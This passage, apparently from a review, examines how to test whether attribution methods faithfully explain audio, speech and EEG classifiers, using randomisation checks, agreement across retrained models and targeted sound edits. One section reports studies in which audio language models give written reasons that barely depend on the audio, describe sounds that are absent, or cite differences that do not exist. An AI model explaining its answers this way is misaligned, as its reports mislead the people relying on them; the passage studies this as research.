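Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reset the weights of image networks to random values, one layer after another, starting at the output. After each step they computed a new saliency map for the same picture and compared it with the original. In a related test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 percent of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures. If its maps look like those of a properly trained network, they give no information about how pictures relate to labels.

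Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, because their maps changed when the weights were randomised. The maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues use a network with one convolutional filter to explain how this can happen. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which neurons around it are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so even an untrained network of this kind produces a map of edges. In a spectrogram, the edges would include the onsets of sounds and the borders of formants, where a phonetician might well expect to find the evidence.

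The result for integrated gradients depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map, and the rank correlation between the absolute scores before and after stayed high. The correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost at once. Both results follow from the formula, which multiplies an average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. If the gradients are random, a pixel far from the baseline still tends to get a large score, but with a random sign. With silence as the baseline, loud samples in a recording would also tend to get large scores, so a map of absolute scores would follow the loudness of the speech even if the network had learned nothing.

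### Results on audio and brain signals

Few researchers have run these tests on audio. Paissan and colleagues randomised a classifier of everyday sounds layer by layer and compared the maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two pictures are, patch by patch. The maps from their own method, L-MAC, soon stopped resembling the originals, while those from Grad-CAM stayed practically the same. Grad-CAM had passed on images, but the difference may be due mainly to how the studies measured similarity. When Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM on their largest image network, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those from guided backpropagation, which failed.

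L-MAC's success is also weaker evidence of faithfulness than it appears. The method trains a second network, the decoder, to turn the classifier's internal activations into a mask over the spectrogram. Randomising the classifier gives the decoder activations unlike those it was trained on, so its masks would probably degrade whether or not the original ones were faithful. Training a new decoder for the randomised classifier would have been a fairer test, but Paissan and colleagues do not mention doing so.

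Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020), in *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation*, tested audioLIME on music, using instruments as the sound sources. They trained networks to tell guitar from piano on music in which drums accompanied only the guitar. When they moved the drums to the piano pieces, accuracy fell from over 99 percent to below 13 percent. When the networks misclassified these pieces as guitar, audioLIME ranked the drums as the most important source more than 99 percent of the time. The researchers then applied audioLIME to ten untrained networks. Because LIME always returns some weights, a single explanation would reveal little, so they counted how often each instrument ranked first across the whole test set. They report that the top-ranked instruments were random, as they should be for untrained networks.

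However, audioLIME was almost certain to pass, because it uses only the network's outputs. Its scores have to change when those outputs respond differently to the same altered recordings. The test is more useful for methods that reuse the input or the network's architecture, such as integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) reports that its method, which scores wavelets (short wave-like components of a signal), also passes, but the test was on an image network.

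The most thorough results come from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. In *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) simulated recordings in which the classes differed in the timing, frequency or scalp position of a response. They compared the maps from twelve methods with this known difference, and then with maps for networks that had random weights or were trained on shuffled labels.

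Plain gradients, which had passed this test on images, produced similar maps before and after randomisation. The maps changed a great deal for LRP, gradients multiplied by the input, and DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference input. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal recommend DeepLift because it also located the planted features well. Part of the difference between methods may arise because these three give both positive and negative scores, whose signs randomisation can flip, whereas many of the other maps contain only positive values. Signs cannot explain all of the difference, because Grad-CAM's maps also contain only positive values and still changed a great deal.

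The test of position on the scalp shows a weakness of using inputs with a planted answer. Score-CAM and Grad-CAM++ matched the planted pattern especially well, yet their maps were among those that changed least when the researchers randomised the network. Perhaps the planted signal stood out so clearly that these methods marked it regardless of what the network had learned. A tester who plants a word in a recording should therefore also compute the location score for an untrained network. If that score is nearly as high, the method is locating the word without showing what the trained network does.

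Other scores for explanations also need to be compared between trained and untrained networks. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) evaluates networks that remove interference from EEG, and on one dataset an untrained network scored slightly higher (0.639) than a trained one (0.618) on one of its measures. The paper therefore considers that measure only after two others have shown that the network does something worth explaining.

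### Why the amount of change does not rank methods

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that a method is not better just because its maps change more when the model is randomised. Binder and several of the others helped develop LRP, which ranks poorly by that measure, but their arguments do not depend on LRP. They began with two tests that gave conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP changed less under randomisation than gradients and integrated gradients did, but clearly beat them when the researchers covered parts of the picture and measured the effect on the output.

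One reason for the conflict is that noisy maps get good scores. For a patch that has means μ_A and μ_B, variances σ_A² and σ_B², and covariance σ_AB in the two maps, the SSIM is

[(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Suppose both variances are 1 and C₂ is 0.01. If the covariance is 0.9, the second factor is 0.90. If it is zero, the factor is 0.005. A program that ignored the network and returned fresh random numbers each time would have a covariance of about zero, so it would pass with an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may be why they do so well. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that random weights may themselves make the gradients noisier, and that the outcome depends on how the tester randomises the weights.

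The maps from before and after the test can also be alike because randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower ones unchanged. The network can be written as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ stands for the lower layers and g for the upper ones. If φ belongs to a speech recogniser and does not respond to anything above 4,000 hertz, the output cannot depend on those frequencies, whatever g does. A faithful map must be blank at those frequencies both before and after randomisation, so the two maps will be alike in that region.

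Some networks have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores, so a faithful explanation should also stay partly the same. Transformers, which many current speech models use, have skip connections too.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) revises the test by choosing tasks in which the explanation should clearly change. It uses pictures that contain both a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both pass this version, so guided backpropagation's original failure may have been partly due to the task. The same design would work for sound. A tester could mix a spoken word with a birdsong, train one network to name the word and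 another to name the bird, and check whether the map moves from the word to the birdsong. Bolaños and colleagues came close to this when they explained two networks' answers for the same recording, which contained a cough.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting explanations, calls the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient. That is reasonable if passing requires only that the map change at all when every layer is randomised. Requiring a large change after randomising a few layers would be too strict, because a faithful map can fail that test.

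### Nine speech models trained alike

The opposite test compares explanations from networks that do the same thing. Shen and colleagues started with wav2vec2, a network trained on unlabelled speech. For each task, they trained it further (fine-tuned it) nine times, changing only the random seed, which sets such things as the starting weights of the new output layer. They then measured how well the explanations agreed within each of the 36 pairs of models.

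The models learned three tasks. The first two, identifying the speaker's gender and identifying the speaker, used 12,040 recordings of 40 people. The third was to identify the intent of a spoken command. An intent consists of an action, an object and a location, such as the kitchen in "turn on the lights in the kitchen". The researchers expected intent to depend on particular words, and gender and identity to depend on properties of the voice.

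They tested plain gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and feature ablation, which is another name for occlusion. Each method scored three versions of the input:

- the waveform;
- a spectrogram, which a fixed calculation turns back into a waveform before it enters the network;
- the output of the network's first, convolutional layers, which the researchers kept unchanged during fine-tuning so that it was identical for all nine models.

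For the waveform, LIME and feature ablation silenced spans of 10 milliseconds, the finest division that the researchers could afford to compute.

To measure inter-seed agreement (ISA), they took the 20 percent of positions with the highest scores for each recording and each model. For models i and j and N recordings,

ISA = (1/N) Σₙ |Tᵢₙ ∩ Tⱼₙ| / |Tᵢₙ|

where Tᵢₙ is the set of top positions in recording n for model i. If a recording has 100 positions, each model has 20 top positions. When the rankings are random, each of model i's 20 positions has a 20 percent chance of being among model j's, so they share four on average, and the ISA is 4/20 = 0.2. A score of 0.6 is therefore only halfway between chance and complete agreement. The researchers measured the chance level by shuffling the scores.

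Most combinations of task, method and input scored below 0.6. Integrated gradients was generally the most consistent method, but it still scored below 0.5 on most tasks. Its best result was on the gender task with the output of the convolutional layers as input, where the median was about 0.7 but scores varied widely between pairs. LIME usually scored barely above chance. Scores depended more on the method than on the input.

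Summing the scores over 20-millisecond frames, or averaging them over words located by forced alignment, did not help. No combination exceeded 0.6 on the intent tasks, which surprised the researchers because averaging usually cancels small random differences. One possible reason is that the many positive and negative scores within a word nearly cancel, leaving a small remainder that can differ from one model to the next.

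With LIME and feature ablation, silencing whole words raised agreement on the intent tasks well above what averaging had achieved, although agreement was lower for location than for action and object. Silencing 10 milliseconds of "kitchen" leaves the word easy to recognise, so the output hardly changes and the scores are mostly noise, whereas silencing the whole word removes the information the model needs to identify the location. For gender and speaker identity, no tested combination of method and input was consistently reliable, presumably because the evidence is spread over the whole recording.

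### The chance level is too low

Comparing with shuffled scores makes the agreement look better than it is, because any two maps of the same recording share some structure. Suppose speech fills 40 of the 100 positions and the rest are silent. Integrated gradients with a baseline of silence gives the silent positions a score of zero. If the two models' gradients are random, about half of the 40 speech positions get positive scores in each model, and these 20 form its top 20 percent. Each of model i's top positions has a 50 percent chance of also being positive for model j, so the ISA is about 0.5, although the models agree only on where the speaker is talking.

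The same applies to LIME and feature ablation, since silencing a part of the recording that is already silent doesn't change the model's output. Real recordings may contain less silence than this example, but 0.2 is still not the right standard. A better one would be the agreement between a trained model and a copy with random weights, which would combine the two tests. A method that marked the loudest parts of every recording would have a perfect ISA, but its agreement with the random copy would be just as high, showing that its explanations don't depend on what the model learned.

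### Unstable methods or different models

Shen and colleagues infer from low agreement that a method is unreliable. This inference holds only if models that start from the same pre-trained network and reach about the same accuracy also rely on similar parts of each recording. If one model recognises a speaker by the pitch of her vowels and another by the way she says "s", their explanations ought to differ, and a faithful method would get a low ISA score.

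As support, the researchers report the models' accuracy and how much the models agreed, measured with Fleiss' κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. They also calculated κ again using only the recordings that at least one of the nine models got wrong.

| Task | Accuracy | κ, all recordings | κ, recordings with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.356 |
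| Speaker | 0.990 | 0.983 | 0.677 |
| Intent: action | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.520 |
| Intent: object | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.602 |
| Intent: location | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.591 |

Models can all be highly accurate and still use different cues, because a recording may contain several cues that are each enough for the right answer. Measuring how often the models agree across all recordings adds almost no evidence that they use the same cues, because high accuracy already guarantees high agreement. Two models that are each right on 99.9 percent of recordings must give the same answer on at least 99.8 percent of them.

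The recordings with errors are more informative, because models that use different cues should fail on different recordings. Agreement on these recordings was only moderate, but errors were so rare that this is weak evidence of a difference. The gender models were tested on about 2,400 recordings, and with an accuracy of 0.999, all nine together can have misclassified at most slightly more than 30. Excluding the recordings that every model got right also lowers κ in itself. The errors therefore don't establish whether the models are equivalent or differ in any important way.

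For the intent tasks, the researchers' own results are better evidence. When they silenced whole words, the nine models largely agreed on which words mattered, so the models can't have relied on very different words. Yet when the researchers averaged finer scores over the same words, agreement stayed below 0.6. The models were the same in both cases, so most of this disagreement probably comes from the methods. The models may still use different fragments of each word, which would explain some of the disagreement at finer resolution.

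Another likely cause of LIME's low scores is that its results can change from one run to the next, as Warnecke and colleagues found on security software. A five-second recording has 500 spans of 10 milliseconds for it to score. Running LIME twice on the same speech model would show how much its results vary.

For gender and speaker identity, both interpretations remain possible. A tester could distinguish them by silencing the parts that rank highest in model A's map and measuring how far model B's score falls, then repeating the test with the parts that rank highest in model B's own map. If both cause a clear and equal fall, the models depend on much the same evidence and the maps differ for some other reason. If model B's score falls only when its own top-ranked parts are silenced, the models rely on different cues and the method has correctly identified them. Redundant cues could still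 make the result unclear.

The importance of stability across retrained models depends on the purpose of the explanation. A bank that wants to know why its speaker-recognition system rejected a customer needs an explanation of that system, even if a retrained copy would have used other cues. Stability matters more to a phonetician studying which sounds carry a speaker's identity, who needs a result that holds across models.

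### Agreement between methods

*How Phonemes Contribute to Deep Speaker Models?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also compares different methods on the same model, to find out which phonemes matter most for recognising a speaker. The researchers joined AudioMNIST recordings of the ten digits into 1,500 test sequences by 60 speakers, and trained four networks, all of which identified every speaker correctly. Two were time-delay networks (TDNNs), whose filters move only along the time axis, and the other two had filters that move along both time and frequency.

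They explained the networks with Layer-CAM and with a form of occlusion that blurs seven time steps at once, then averaged the scores over each phoneme. The table gives the rank correlation between the two methods.

| What the researchers ranked | Smaller TDNN | Larger TDNN | Smaller time-frequency network | Larger time-frequency network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps in each recording | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.141 | 0.323 |
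| Phonemes in each recording | 0.880 | 0.885 | 0.240 | 0.331 |
| Phonemes, averaged over all recordings | 0.952 | 0.908 | 0.190 | 0.445 |

Li and colleagues take the high correlations on the TDNNs as confirmation of both methods. They blame Layer-CAM for the lower correlations on the other two networks, and suspect that the cause was adding up its scores over all frequencies. The correlations in the table cannot show which method failed. Layer-CAM's earlier success on spliced recordings was also on a network with time-frequency filters, but it came from combining maps from several layers, and here the researchers used only the last convolutional layer.

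Other results from the study do favour occlusion. Its average ranking of phonemes was much the same for all four networks, with correlations above 0.92, so Layer-CAM on the time-frequency networks is the exception. But this argument assumes that the four networks rely on the same phonemes, which is what Li and colleagues wanted to establish. This agreement across networks is also much easier to achieve than the agreement Shen and colleagues measured, because averaging over 1,500 recordings removes most of the differences between single explanations.

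Occlusion and Layer-CAM both ranked vowels above consonants, but they may agree because they share a bias towards loud sounds, and vowels are generally louder. Occlusion may favour loud sounds, just as deletion tests can, and Layer-CAM multiplies gradients by activations, which may be larger for loud sounds. Li and colleagues do not compare either method with a ranking by loudness. The importance of phonemes correlated at about 0.55 to 0.70 between recordings of the same speaker, but much less between speakers. This suggests that loudness is not the whole explanation, because vowels are louder than most consonants for everyone.

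Methods can also agree because they are nearly the same calculation. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that, on certain simple networks, common versions of LRP and DeepLift reduce to the gradient multiplied by the input. If all three methods give the same map on such a network, the three maps count as only one piece of evidence.

When cues are redundant, different methods can give the same wrong result. Suppose a model computes f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) and ignores x₃, and all three inputs equal 1. Removing either x₁ or x₂ leaves the output at 1, so occlusion scores both at zero. A small change in either also leaves the output at 1, so their gradients are zero too. Both methods therefore score x₁ and x₂ no higher than x₃, which is wrong because removing x₁ and x₂ together reduces the output to zero.

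## Explanations in words, phonemes and pitch, tested by changing the sound

Two maps can agree and both be wrong, and a map of thousands of scores rarely amounts to a claim that anyone could refute. A tester can learn more by restating the scores as a claim in familiar units, such as "this network tells men from women by the pitch of the voice". If the claim is true, raising the pitch of a man's recording should make the network classify it as female. The tester can check this by changing only the pitch and running the network on the new recording. A deletion test can show that a region of the sound matters, but this kind of test can also show which property of the region matters.

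### Giving men's recordings the pitch of women's

The vocal cords vibrate at a rate called the fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch. They also produce energy at whole multiples of that rate, called harmonics, so a voice with a fundamental of 120 hertz has harmonics at 240, 360 and so on. Becker and colleagues trained a network to recognise the speaker's gender from spectrograms of digits spoken by 12 women and 12 men, and it was right for 95.87 percent of test recordings. LRP placed most of the relevance at low frequencies, so Becker and colleagues proposed that the network relied on the fundamental and the harmonics just above it.

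To test this, they stretched the frequency axis of the men's spectrograms by a factor of 1.5 and shrank the women's by a factor of 0.66. This would move a man's fundamental frequency from 120 hertz to 180, for example, and a woman's from 210 to 139, each into the range typical of the other sex. Accuracy fell to 20.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points across the four splits of the data, so the network now named the wrong sex about 80 percent of the time.

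This fall to 20 percent is much stronger evidence than a fall to 50 percent, which is the chance level here. Almost any damage to a recording can push accuracy towards chance, because a confused network that guesses, or gives the same answer to everything, is right about half the time. To score 20 percent, the network had to give mostly one answer to the stretched recordings and mostly the other to the shrunken ones. That could still happen by luck, because if each distortion pushed the network towards an arbitrary answer, one combination in four would reverse the answers for both sexes. A tester could check for this by also shrinking the men's spectrograms and stretching the women's, which should leave the answers unchanged if the claim is right.

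However, stretching the frequency axis also moves the formants, which, like pitch, are higher in women than in men, typically by about 15 to 20 percent. The experiment therefore shows that the network relies on how high the patterns in the spectrogram lie, but it cannot separate the effect of pitch from that of formants. The relevance map cannot separate them either, because the lowest formants also lie at fairly low frequencies. Speech software can change either one without changing the other. If the answers flipped only when the pitch changed, that would confirm the claim.

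The result is also less informative about LRP than about the network. Pitch is a well-known difference between men's and women's voices, as Becker and colleagues point out, so a phonetician could have proposed the same experiment without seeing a map. Crediting LRP would require showing that its map led to a better prediction than an informed guess.

### Carrying scores over from samples to frequencies

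Becker and colleagues could read a claim about frequency off the map because this network took spectrograms. A network that takes a waveform gets a score for every pressure value instead, and nobody can read a pitch from those. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, found a way to convert them. A Fourier transform T rewrites a recording x as a sum of pure tones, and the inverse transform T⁻¹ adds the tones up again. They place both in front of the network f:

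f(x) = f(T⁻¹(T(x)))

The two steps cancel out, so the network's output stays the same and nobody has to retrain it. Between the two steps, however, the input consists of tones, and LRP can pass its scores back to that point. Suppose tone k contributes cₖₙ to the pressure value xₙ, so that xₙ = Σₖ cₖₙ. LRP divides the relevance Rₙ of that value in proportion to the contributions, and each tone adds up its shares over all moments:

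Rₖ = Σₙ (cₖₙ/xₙ) Rₙ

If a pressure value of 3 is the sum of 4 from a low tone and −1 from a high tone, and its relevance is 6, then the low tone gets a relevance of 8 and the high tone gets −2, which still add up to 6.

The conversion is exact because the transform loses no information and the contributions of the tones add up to the pressure value, which keeps the total relevance the same. The formula divides by xₙ, which can be close to zero, but under most LRP rules the relevance of a value shrinks along with the value, so the ratio stays bounded. To keep a time axis as well, one transforms short windows, as for a spectrogram. Together the windows must cover every moment. If each stretch of time must also keep its own total relevance, the windows cannot overlap and therefore need sharp edges, which smear each tone over neighbouring frequencies. Even an exact conversion carries over any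 errors in LRP's original scores for the pressure values.

Vielhaben and colleagues checked the conversion on artificial signals, training a small network to detect which of four tones were present. With little noise, 94 percent of the positive relevance fell on the right tones, and with more noise 80 percent. When they used windows a tenth as long as the signal, the figure dropped to 36 percent even with little noise, because short windows cannot separate close frequencies. Integrated gradients scored the same as LRP. The network was nearly linear, and the two methods give the same results on linear networks, so the experiment tests the conversion, not LRP.

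Vielhaben and colleagues then explained a network that recognises the speaker's sex from the waveform. Relevance was spread fairly evenly over the loud parts of the recording. Across frequencies, it peaked for women at 182 to 255 hertz and again at 392 to 487. The fundamental of women's voices usually lies between 165 and 255 hertz, so these peaks fit the fundamental and the first harmonic above it. A second network, trained directly on frequencies, relied mostly on the fundamental, but for women it also used 18 to 20 hertz, which is below the range of any voice and which they attributed to noise. If these explanations are right, filtering out the harmonics should harm the first network more than the second, and filtering out everything below 25 hertz should change some of the second network's answers for women.

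In another experiment they added pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, to every spoken "zero" in the training data. The resulting network labelled 98 percent of recordings with added noise "zero", whatever the digit. The answer changed as predicted, as it did for Becker and colleagues. In the example they show, the map over time differed from that of a normal network only in marking the silent beginning and end of the recording. The map over frequency put the relevance below 50 hertz. A map over frequency could also reveal a constant difference between microphones, which no explanation in terms of time can locate.

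Vielhaben and colleagues' last case is a network that classifies heartbeats in electrocardiograms. For 44.3 percent of test recordings, the most relevant frequency was zero, which is the mean of the signal. They conclude that the network uses a shortcut instead of the wave shapes cardiologists use. That conclusion is plausible but untested. They had padded every beat to the same length, so the mean may partly reflect how long the beat lasted, which a cardiologist would care about. Adding a small constant to a recording would show whether the mean itself matters.

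LRP needs access to the network's internals. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) describes FreqRISE, which adapts RISE to frequencies and works with any model, but needs many altered copies of the input and often produces noisy maps.

### Words, pitch and speed

Frequencies are a natural unit of explanation for voices but not for commands or emotions. In *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2024) explain a classifier both in terms of words and in terms of pitch, speed, noise and echo. They tested the method on English voice commands, Italian commands and acted emotional speech.

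For words, they find each word's time span automatically and silence words one at a time, or in random combinations as LIME does. In "Turn up the bedroom heat", silencing "bedroom" lowered the probability of the location "bedroom" by 0.997, and silencing "up" lowered that of the action "increase" by 0.545. For the other properties, they make t altered copies x̃ᵢ of the recording x and average the fall in the probability of the predicted class:

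r = (1/t) Σᵢ [f(x) − f(x̃ᵢ)]

They shift the pitch by up to five semitones in either direction, change the duration to between 55 and 145 percent of the original, add white noise at 11 levels, and simulate rooms of five sizes.

They evaluated only the word scores for faithfulness. The table shows how far the probability fell when they silenced the top-ranked words (a large fall is good) and when they kept only those words (a small fall is good).

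| Ranking of words | English: action | English: object | English: location | Italian: intent | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top words silenced, LIME | 0.638 | 0.663 | 0.481 | 0.723 | 0.484 |
| Top words silenced, random | 0.299 | 0.251 | 0.192 | 0.325 | 0.274 |
| Only top words kept, LIME | 0.165 | 0.077 | 0.054 | 0.139 | 0.264 |
| Only top words kept, random | 0.483 | 0.447 | 0.338 | 0.558 | 0.454 |

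LIME clearly beats the random ranking everywhere. Its lead is smallest on emotion, as one would expect if tone of voice carries much of the emotion. But the test silences words, as LIME does, a connection Pastor and colleagues acknowledge. The random ranking is also easy to beat because it often picks words like "the". Ranking words by length, which also ignores the network, would have been a harder comparison.

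Thirty-five people who knew something about machine learning also rated, from 1 to 4, how plausible the word explanations for commands were. The average was 3.13 for English and 3.37 for Italian. When people expect "bedroom" to matter for the location "bedroom", a high rating shows that the explanation matched their expectation.

The scores for pitch and speed are harder to interpret than those for words. Each comes from an experiment that shows the model reacted, but it may have reacted to something other than the named property. In one recording, a speaker says "It's really romantic" while laughing, and the model gives the label "happy" a probability of 0.95. Lowering the pitch by half a semitone, or about 3 percent, reduced this to 0.329. A change this small is unlikely to remove the happiness from a voice. Pitch-shifting software adds artifacts and often moves the formants too, so the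 model may have reacted to the processing. Shifting the pitch down and then back up would restore the pitch but leave the artifacts, showing how much of the effect they cause.

The direction of an effect can also count against a claim. For the sentence "What am I gonna do, huh?", speeding up the recording lowered the probability of "sad" by 0.97 on average. Pastor and colleagues find this plausible because speaking rate helps to convey sadness. But if the model associated slow speech with sadness, slowing the recording down should have raised the probability or left it unchanged. Instead, the probability fell by 0.81. The model evidently responded to speed changes, but not as the simple claim predicts. Extreme changes can also make words unintelligible, which Pastor and colleagues suspect happened when they nearly doubled the speed of a command.

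### Choosing units before or after the explanation

Fucci, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability for Speech Models*, object to cutting a recording into words before explaining it. A model processes samples or short frames, and nobody knows whether it relies on stretches shorter or longer than a word. A tester who silences only whole words cannot discover that a word's final "s" was enough to produce the output. They recommend scoring the smallest available units and grouping the scores into phonemes or words afterwards.

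Fucci and colleagues also want explanations to cover every dimension of the input that the model receives. For recognisers that take spectrograms as input, some researchers have scored only stretches of time, which hides any reliance on particular frequencies. Explanations in words can similarly miss the pitch and pauses that let a listener distinguish "You got the joke right" from "You got the joke, right?" Fucci and colleagues weigh this completeness against the reader's needs. A full map of time and frequency may be more accurate than a list of words, but a layperson can do little with it. Even specialists have trouble with some inputs, such as the coefficients that Markert and colleagues explained, because those inputs do not correspond to anything with a familiar name.

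The advice to group afterwards suits some methods better than others. LRP's scores add up, so the relevance of a word is the sum over its samples. Summing does not work for the effects of silencing, because redundant fragments of a word can each score zero even though silencing the whole word removes the answer. For methods that silence parts of the recording, it seems better to start with words, as Shen and colleagues' results also suggest, and then divide the ones that matter into smaller pieces.

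### Written explanations by audio language models

An audio language model takes a recording and a question and answers in text. It can also write out its reasons, such as that a dog is barking in the background, so its explanation is already in terms people understand. A tester can change the sound to find out whether the reasons depend on the recording, and edit the written reasons to find out whether the answer depends on them.

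In *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni by replacing recordings with silence. Another language model rated how similar the models' reasons remained, from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (the same meaning). On one set of 1,000 questions, Audio Flamingo 3 averaged 3.65 when the whole recording was silenced and 4.41 when only a fifth was. It often described sounds that were not there, while Qwen2.5-Omni more often wrote that it could hear nothing. The ratings need a baseline because the question and answer options suggest much of the wording. Comparing the reasons a model gives for two different recordings with the same question could provide one.

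The reasons depended only loosely on the sound, but the answers did depend on their content. The answers often changed when Mousavi and colleagues cut the reasons short, inserted mistakes into them or replaced them with filler text. Paraphrasing the reasons left the answers almost unchanged.

Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, tested six models that judge the quality of speech. For the five models that can compare clips, they played two copies of the same clip, one 6 decibels louder than the other. The models preferred the louder copy at a rate of 0.578, where 0.5 means no preference. One model's explanations never used a word for loudness, and other changes, such as added silence, were mentioned in at most a few percent of explanations. When a clip repeated its words, four of the models mentioned the repetition more often, in 5.7 to 27.9 percent of cases.

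An explanation may be right to leave out loudness, since a rate of 0.578 means that loudness decided only a small share of the comparisons. The repeated references to naturalness and prosody are stronger evidence of a fault. The two copies had identical prosody, so an explanation that cites one copy's better intonation describes a difference that does not exist. However, Huo and colleagues searched for words from fixed lists, and a judge may have used "clearer" to refer to loudness.

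*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) tests models with the same words spoken in two ways. The model must choose the fitting reply to each version, and that reply differs between the two, so a model that uses only the words cannot consistently get both right.

Xiao and Dang (2026), in *VeriSpoof*, train a model to detect faked speech and output reasons in a fixed form that a program can check. The reasons include the noise level and the times at which the model detects synthetic speech. Its descriptions of noise and loudness were right for 88 to 100 percent of recordings. But these descriptions are not supposed to affect the verdict, so their accuracy does not show why the model reached it. Xiao and Dang point out that a model can reach a verdict from the audio and merely generate reasons that match it.

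To prevent this, they reversed the statement about synthetic speech in some training examples and trained the model to follow the reversed statement. In a later test with new wording, the verdict followed a reversed statement 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 73.8 percent without this training. The verdict now depends on the stated reason, but if the model reports a synthetic passage that isn't there, the verdict will follow that false report. A test of the whole chain from audio to statement to verdict would replace the synthetic passage with genuine speech and check that both the statement and the verdict change.

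Removing only the sound that an explanation cites may not be enough to test the explanation. In *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence*, Zhang, Li and Du (2026) used mixtures of known sounds to test models' answers rather than written reasons. They asked a model whether a mixture contained a creaking door, and measured the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". The difference was 3.63 for the full mixture and 2.87 without the creak, so the creak seemed to support the answer. But it fell to 0.88 when the footsteps were removed and the creak was kept, so the model favored "yes" more strongly for a recording without the creak than for one with it. Of 18,911 correct answers by eight models, 6.3 percent failed the test because some version containing the sound scored no higher than the version without it. Removing only the sound in question would have missed 42.5 percent of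 these failures.

### Properties that nobody can name or change alone

All these tests start with a property that someone thought of. When Becker and colleagues explained a network that recognises digits, the maps differed from digit to digit, but the patterns were hard to connect to phonemes, so they had no claim about phonemes to test. Converting the scores to another unit can suggest a property, as it did with the 18 to 20 hertz that nobody would have expected to matter for women's voices, but only if the new unit can express that property. Hoarseness, for example, comes partly from small irregularities in the timing of the vocal cords, which spread over many frequencies and would not stand out in a map of either time or frequency.

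An explanation that names one property of the sound is hard to test if that property normally changes together with others. When people raise their voices in anger, the pitch, the loudness and the share of energy at high frequencies all rise. If a tester raises only the pitch, the resulting voice is one that rarely occurs in nature, and the network may react to its strangeness. If she changes everything that normally goes with anger, she cannot tell which of the changes mattered.

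## Listening tests and user studies

People can often recognise a sound that they cannot describe. A listener can hear that a voice is hoarse without being able to say which irregularities in the signal make it so. Some researchers therefore turn attribution scores back into sound, so that people can hear the part of the recording that supposedly drove the model's answer. Others do not use sound even where listeners would easily understand it. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* cites work on detecting emergency sirens that explains the answers with importance scores for numerical features. Listenable explanations let researchers question people without technical training, but an explanation that sounds convincing may still be unfaithful to the model.

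### From a mask to a sound

A listenable explanation usually starts from a mask M, which gives each cell of the spectrogram a number between 0 (remove) and 1 (keep). Multiplying the spectrogram by the mask gives another spectrogram, which nobody can play. The calculation behind a spectrogram produces two numbers for each cell. The magnitude X is the strength of a frequency at that moment, and the phase φ is the point that the wave has reached in its cycle. A spectrogram shows only the magnitude, but a program needs both to rebuild the waveform. The usual solution is to reuse the phase of the original recording and apply the inverse transform T⁻¹:

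x′ = T⁻¹(M · X · e^{iφ})

Here x′ is the sound that people hear. If M is 1 everywhere, x′ is simply the original recording.

A mel spectrogram cannot be converted back into sound exactly, because it merges neighbouring frequencies into bands. L-MAC, a method by Paissan and colleagues, therefore applies the mask to an ordinary spectrogram and then computes the mel bands that the classifier needs. This hardly changes the faithfulness scores. On mixtures of two sounds, the part kept by the mask raised the classifier's confidence for 60.6 percent of recordings, compared with 60.3 percent when the mask was applied to the mel spectrogram itself.

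The spectrogram of the resulting sound, x′, usually differs slightly from M · X, which is what the classifier receives. The windows of a spectrogram overlap, so after masking there is usually no waveform that matches all of them exactly. A tester can check whether the difference matters by running the classifier on x′. When two sounds share a cell, a mask can only keep both, remove both or make both quieter.

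Any attribution map can be made audible in a similar way, including an unfaithful one. Bicer, Götz and colleagues (2022) took a network that recognises the type of surroundings a recording was made in, and turned maps from Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation into filters. Guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised an image network. If the same is true for sound, a filter based on guided backpropagation could isolate the onsets of sounds and seem sensible to a listener even if the network had learned nothing.

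### How L-MAC learns its masks

L-MAC's decoder, the network that produces the mask, takes the activations from four deep layers of the classifier and enlarges them step by step to the size of the spectrogram. The classifier's weights stay fixed while the decoder learns. Let p_kept be the probability that the classifier assigns to its original answer when it receives only the kept part, M · X. Let p_removed be the same probability for the rest of the recording, (1 − M) · X. Training minimises

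−a log p_kept + b log p_removed + c ΣM

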